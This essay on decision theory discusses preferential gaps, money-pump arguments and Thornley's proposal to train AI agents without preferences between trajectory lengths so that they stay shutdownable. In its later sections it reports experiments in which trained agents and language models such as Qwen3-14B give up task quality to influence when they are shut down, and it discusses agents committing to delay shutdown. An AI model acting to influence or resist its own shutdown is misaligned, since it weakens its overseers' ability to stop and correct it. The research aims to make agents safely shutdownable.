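The same two researchers have also tested whether people accept the description of the hard case. In their 2016 study, 42 people said a career as a lawyer was neither better nor worse than one as an artist. Of these, 33 gave the same answer when the legal career included two extra holidays, and 20 of the 33 then said the legal career was better with the holidays than without them. So about three fifths of those who accepted the first two judgements accepted all three judgements that make up the hard case.

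In Study 1A of their 2017 paper, Reuter and Messerli assigned 151 people to a choice between drinks, events or courses of study. Each person named two options where they couldn't say that either was better. The researchers then offered a 5% discount on one of them. They classed people who still said that neither option was better as facing a hard case, and asked them to compare the discounted option with the same option at full price. Another 103 people answered only this last kind of question.

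| | Hard case: discounted option better than the same option at full price | Asked that question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 6 of 21 (29%) | 85.3% |
| Events | 3 of 14 (21%) | 91.1% |
| Courses of study | 17 of 29 (59%) | 88.6% |

Most people who had already accepted the other parts of the hard case rejected the premise that a drink or event is better with a discount than without, though a safer premise is hard to imagine.

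Part of the drop could be a selection effect, since people who don't care about a 5% discount will ignore it when comparing tea with coffee and so end up in the hard-case group. But this can't explain all of it. About 15% of those who answered the single question about drinks did not call the discounted drink better, and 38% of the people in the drinks condition faced a hard case. Even if everyone indifferent to discounts landed in the hard-case group, they would make up only about two fifths of it, whereas 15 of the 21 people in it saw no improvement. The groups are small, but the order of the questions seems to have changed people's answers.

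Reuter and Messerli suggest that people sort options into coarse categories. On this account, participants decided that the discount was too small to matter when choosing between two drinks, and carried this attitude over to the next question. In the 2016 paper, Reuter and Messerli also considered more mundane explanations, such as that people who have answered "neither" twice may do so a third time out of inattention.

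They think the importance of the choice explains why the students behaved differently, and tried to isolate it in Study 1B, where 161 people chose between two countries, with a bonus of a dollar a week as the small improvement. Of those facing a hard case, 13 of 39 accepted all the judgements for a one-year stay and 22 of 42 for a 25-year stay, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.084). But a dollar a week adds up to about $52 over one year and $1,300 over 25, so we can't tell whether people responded to the importance of the choice or the size of the improvement.

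The experiments illustrate the general point behind the 2010 critique, that a claim supported on its own may lose that support once we accept other claims. They don't test the particular conflict that Gustafsson and Espinoza allege, because the questionnaire covered only judgements that are part of the description of the hard case and didn't ask about PI-transitivity.

It's also unclear what the answers imply about rationality. Reuter and Messerli describe people who accept the whole hard case as violating transitivity, but they mean *negative* transitivity, the principle that if x is not better than y, and y is not better than z, then x is not better than z. An agent that compares careers criterion by criterion violates this principle even though its weak preferences are transitive. So these participants needn't have made any mistake, and those who denied that a discount is an improvement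 may have reasoned badly. The answers also don't show whether anyone had a preferential gap, since a participant could choose "neither better nor worse" because they were indifferent, because they had a gap, or because the comparison was indeterminate.

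## What the critique implies for coherent agents and for AI shutdown proposals

Even if the small-improvement argument fails, anyone who thinks preferential gaps are irrational still has to say what an agent with gaps does wrong. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson answers that such an agent will pay for something it could have kept for free.

### A money pump against gaps

Gustafsson starts with a non-forcing money pump like the one that works on hard-case preferences. An agent has the legal career a and a preferential gap between the philosophical career b and both a and a−, the legal career with $1,000 less pay. The agent may exchange a for b and then b for a−, even though it could have kept a. Gustafsson points out that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the agent may stop at b, and then the exploiter has only traded b for a.

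He then argues that the first exchange is a mistake even if the agent then keeps b. If the agent accepts both offers, it knowingly ends up with a− when a was available, which is irrational, so at least one of the two choices must have been irrational. The first must be, because by the second choice a is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer b to a−. And since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does later, the first exchange is irrational whatever happens next. This gives a precautionary rule that an agent shouldn't pass up an option if it could then end up with a worse version of that option and the only other possible result is something it doesn't prefer to the worse version.

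The rule protects the agent from the first pump, since it will now keep a. But Gustafsson uses the same rule to build a second pump, in which the agent gets up to four offers. Accepting one ends the series, and refusing all four leaves it with a. In the table, a−− is slightly worse than a−, and b− is slightly worse than b. The agent works out what it would do at each offer, starting from the last.

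| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Gets b− | Keeps a | Either, because it has a gap between them |
| 3 | Gets b | Goes on to offer 4 | Accepts, because refusing could leave it with b− |
| 2 | Gets a−− | Goes on to offer 3, and so gets b | Either, because it has a gap between them |
| 1 | Gets a− | Goes on to offer 2 | Accepts, because refusing could leave it with a−− |

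So the agent takes the first offer and ends up with a−, although it could have kept a by refusing four times. This pump is forcing for an agent that follows the precautionary rule.

Apart from the premises behind that rule, the main assumptions are that the agent reasons backwards from the last choice, and that a gap which survives worsening one option also survives worsening the other. Gustafsson doesn't assume transitivity here, though his later argument for transitivity assumes completeness. Anyone who accepts both arguments must conclude that hard-case preferences are irrational, and so reject the first claim in the inconsistent triad. Gustafsson's 2022 book would therefore refute the small-improvement argument outright, which he and Espinoza don't try to do in their 2010 paper.

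### Sticking to a plan

One premise behind the precautionary rule is that a rational choice depends only on the options still available. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies to money-pump arguments that an agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. In earlier work he suggested the familiar rule of never accepting an option worse than one already given up. Under this rule, an agent that refuses b at the third offer will also refuse b− at the fourth, and so keep a. If it refuses a− at the start, it will also refuse a−−, so it can turn down the first offer without risk and will finish with a or b. Sami Petersen treated this kind of reply more formally in 2023, with theorems about a choice rule that keeps agents with incomplete preferences from following a plan when they could have followed a better one.

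Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to stick to plans in this way, but he denies that it does. The agent planned to avoid b− only because b was better. By the fourth offer, b is no longer available and the agent has no preference between b− and a, so it is hard to see what would be wrong with taking b−. Thornley thinks this hardly matters when we are designing artificial agents, because an agent can stick to a plan even if doing so is irrational in some sense. That is a good answer for the purpose of designing agents, but it doesn't show that preferential gaps are rational.

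In *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, Yan agrees with Gustafsson that only available options matter, but denies that people who pump themselves are less rational for it. Suppose two people now face the same choice between careers a and b, which seem incomparable to both of them. The first has b, having turned down a better legal career, a+. The second has a, having turned down a better philosophical career, b+. If either switches, they will have less than they could have had. If that made switching less rational than staying, something about the two careers would have to favor b in the first case and a in the second, which is impossible because the careers are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in what each person turned down earlier, and Yan regards that as a sunk cost, which people may use to break a tie but aren't rationally required to.

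Yan supports this by treating a person's earlier and later selves as two players in a game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can choose rationally and still get an outcome that is worse for both. Yan constructs a similar game for two parents who want exactly the same things for their child, so the problem doesn't require competing interests. One response is that the parents should agree on a plan beforehand, which a single agent can do more easily than two people can. Yan excludes such plans by assumption, so the argument has less force against someone who thinks a rational agent would make one. But it has the advantage of requiring only that options *seem* incomparable, so it doesn't depend on the small-improvement argument.

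### Why complete preferences make an agent care about shutdown

Thornley is interested in gaps because of the shutdown problem, which is how to make capable AI agents that are useful but won't resist shutdown. Training them to want what we want would help but might fail, so he proposes gaps as a backup. He calls a possible "life" of an agent a trajectory, and its length is the time until shutdown.

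Suppose an agent has complete preferences and is indifferent between a short trajectory s and a long trajectory l. If l gets slightly better, PI-transitivity implies that the agent prefers it to s, so the agent has a reason to resist shutdown. If s gets slightly better instead, the agent has a reason to cause shutdown. Thornley calls this a knife edge. Savage's small bonus relies on the same fact, that indifference is the only attitude that even the smallest bonus removes.

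Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST). A misaligned agent that cares about paperclips would then prefer making more of them to making fewer in the same time, but it would have no preference between a short life with ten paperclips and a long life with a million. No improvement to either life could give it a preference, just as no salary could make the toy agent prefer one career to the other.

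In practice, agents can seldom choose a trajectory with certainty. Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions together make an agent neutral, which roughly means that it won't accept worse results at each trajectory length to change how likely each length is. Suppose an agent has a 65% chance of an early shutdown and a 35% chance of a late one. Its work will score 3 points if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. The agent can spend time lowering the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but its work will then score only 1 or 7. This would raise its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent will still refuse, because it would score less whether shutdown came early or late.

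### Rewarding varied choice

Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers x to y if it would always choose x over y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. So to train an agent towards POST, we need it to choose randomly between trajectory lengths and to choose the best trajectory of whichever length it picks.

Ordinary training tends to produce agents that always do the same thing in the same situation. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, therefore had agents repeat a task many times without being able to tell the runs apart, and lowered the reward for choosing the same length too often. They first divide the agent's ordinary reward by the most it could have earned at the length it chose. In run number i, they then multiply the result by

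λ^(N − (i − 1)/k)

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, k is the number of available lengths, and N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length. For example, let λ be 0.9 and suppose there are two lengths. If the agent chose the long one in three of the first four runs, then in the fifth run the multiplier is 0.9 for the long length and about 1.11 for the short one.

The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between run lengths. The best it can do is choose each length with equal probability and then do as well as possible at that length. Thornley and colleagues proved that every optimal policy does this. They also trained simple agents in nine small grids, where they collected coins and could press a button to delay the end of the run. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs while collecting coins effectively.

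### Results with neural networks and language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the method on neural networks in new grids and on language models. Their neutrality score is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length and 1 for one that chooses each of two lengths half the time. Their usefulness score is the share of the points available at the chosen length that the agent gets. In the grids, agents trained with a conventional reward had a neutrality of 0 and a usefulness of 0.67 or 0.64, depending on the training algorithm. The new reward raised neutrality to 0.75 and 0.77, and usefulness to 0.74 with both algorithms. The gain in usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choice prevents overfitting.

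For the language models, they wrote 2,048 training prompts, each describing a task and asking the model to choose when to shut down and how good its work should be. They then tested the models on 500 new, similar prompts and on 500 gambles like the one above, in which influencing the shutdown time raises the expected score but lowers the score at each length. Another 300 gambles offered a gain in expected score of only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table gives the results from the October 2026 revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, with the conventional reward first in each cell and the new reward second.

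| Model | Neutrality | Pays to influence shutdown | Pays when the gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

The neutrality scores are high, given that with so few answers per prompt even a perfectly random model would average about 0.90. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above. But a neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown, and on the main test the trained models did so in about two thirds or more of their answers. So Thornley's proof applies only weakly to these models. They may not satisfy POST closely enough, or they may violate one of the proof's other conditions.

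The drop doesn't seem to be mere noise. Noise would pull the rates towards 50%, but two of the models fell below 50% when the gain was small. The trained models still influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved the score at one length without lowering it at the other. An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported a larger effect in two smaller models. In Qwen3-8B, for instance, the average probability of giving something up to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30. The researchers reran the experiments after finding that the order of the options had partly caused some of the earlier results.

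Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality reduces performance too much. If pressing a button gives an agent time to collect many more coins, an agent trained for neutrality will still press it only half the time, however many coins are at stake. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best it could have done at the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to measure usefulness without that restriction. Thornley and colleagues point out that a deployed agent would face gambles over lengths, so it wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown. But it would still not give up a little quality for more time, even when its user would gladly make that trade.

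### Would the gaps last?

A capable agent might also get rid of its gaps. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to make commitments that complete them. They assume that an agent with a gap between two options keeps the one it has. Suppose such an agent is equally likely to face either of two choices. In one, it has s and can swap it for l+, an improved version of the long trajectory. In the other, it has l and can swap it for s+. If it never swaps, it has an equal chance of s and l. If it commits in advance to swapping in both cases, it has an equal chance of s+ and l+. Its chance of a short life stays the same, and it does better whether its life is short or long. So it should commit, and it will then act in each case as if it preferred the swap. With enough such commitments, it would behave as if its preferences were complete.

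Thornley's agents choose at random when they lack a preference, rather than sticking with what they have. He notes that some choices have no status quo to stick with. But random choice doesn't remove the incentive to commit in this example. Without the commitment, the agent would get each of the four trajectories a quarter of the time, and the commitment would still improve its results at both lengths.

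His other answer concerns a related worry, that agents will complete their preferences to protect themselves from money pumps. He says an agent that sticks to its plans is already safe from money pumps without completing its preferences. This seems right, but the agent in the example commits in order to gain something, and being good at sticking to plans makes committing easier.

It is less clear how much this matters for shutdown. The commitment leaves the overall chance of an early shutdown unchanged, so it doesn't give the agent a general motive to survive. But the agent would delay shutdown in one situation in return for hastening it in another, which its overseers might not accept. To make the commitment, the agent would have to foresee opportunities to do both. This assessment is an inference from Thornley's definition of neutrality, and he may have further conditions that rule out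 such commitments.

The 2010 critique concerns whether gaps are rational, not whether training can produce them or whether they would last. Thornley uses an ice cream example to argue that gaps are possible. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and yet prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. For his purposes, it is enough that an agent can choose like this. Irrationality would matter if it gave a capable agent a reason to change, for instance because its gaps were losing it money. The 2022 money pump might give such a reason to an agent that can't stick to plans, but the 2010 paper doesn't claim that gaps cause any loss.

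### Reading gaps from choices

The ice cream example has the structure of a hard case, and Thornley takes choices like these to imply that the agent's preferences are incomplete. This is the small-improvement argument applied to behavior. But an agent with intransitive indifference, who ranks pistachio as exactly equal to both kinds of mint, would make the same choices. So to infer that the agent's preferences are incomplete, we need PI-transitivity or its weaker version, unless we define incomplete preferences by such choices.

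In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes preferential gaps from indifference by definition. He stipulates that a gap between two options persists under at least some small worsenings of one of them, and that indifference doesn't. Without some difference of this kind, he says, we could replace every indifference in a coherent agent's preferences with a gap and the agent would be no easier to exploit. But he doesn't define indifference in a way that makes it transitive, because he wants to argue for transitivity.

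This stipulation, like defining indifference as interchangeability, seems to make the second premise of the small-improvement argument unnecessary, although this is an inference and Gustafsson doesn't present it that way. The reasons for the two premises could then no longer conflict, and the argument's success would depend on whether the money pump for completeness works.

For the shutdown proposal, it probably doesn't matter whether an agent's lack of preference is called a gap or intransitive indifference. Thornley counts any random choice as a lack of preference, so an agent with intransitive indifference between trajectories of different lengths would satisfy POST as well as one with gaps. Completeness and PI-transitivity together imply that if an agent lacks a preference between two options, slightly improving either one makes the agent prefer it. An agent can avoid this by violating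 either condition, as we would expect from Raleigh's reversed argument.

The dominance pump with three lottery tickets does not separate the two descriptions here, even though it works against agents with intransitive indifference but not against agents with gaps. Thornley's agents choose between probability distributions over trajectories, so, like someone who cares only about the chances of getting each career, they have no reason to pay for a swap under either description.
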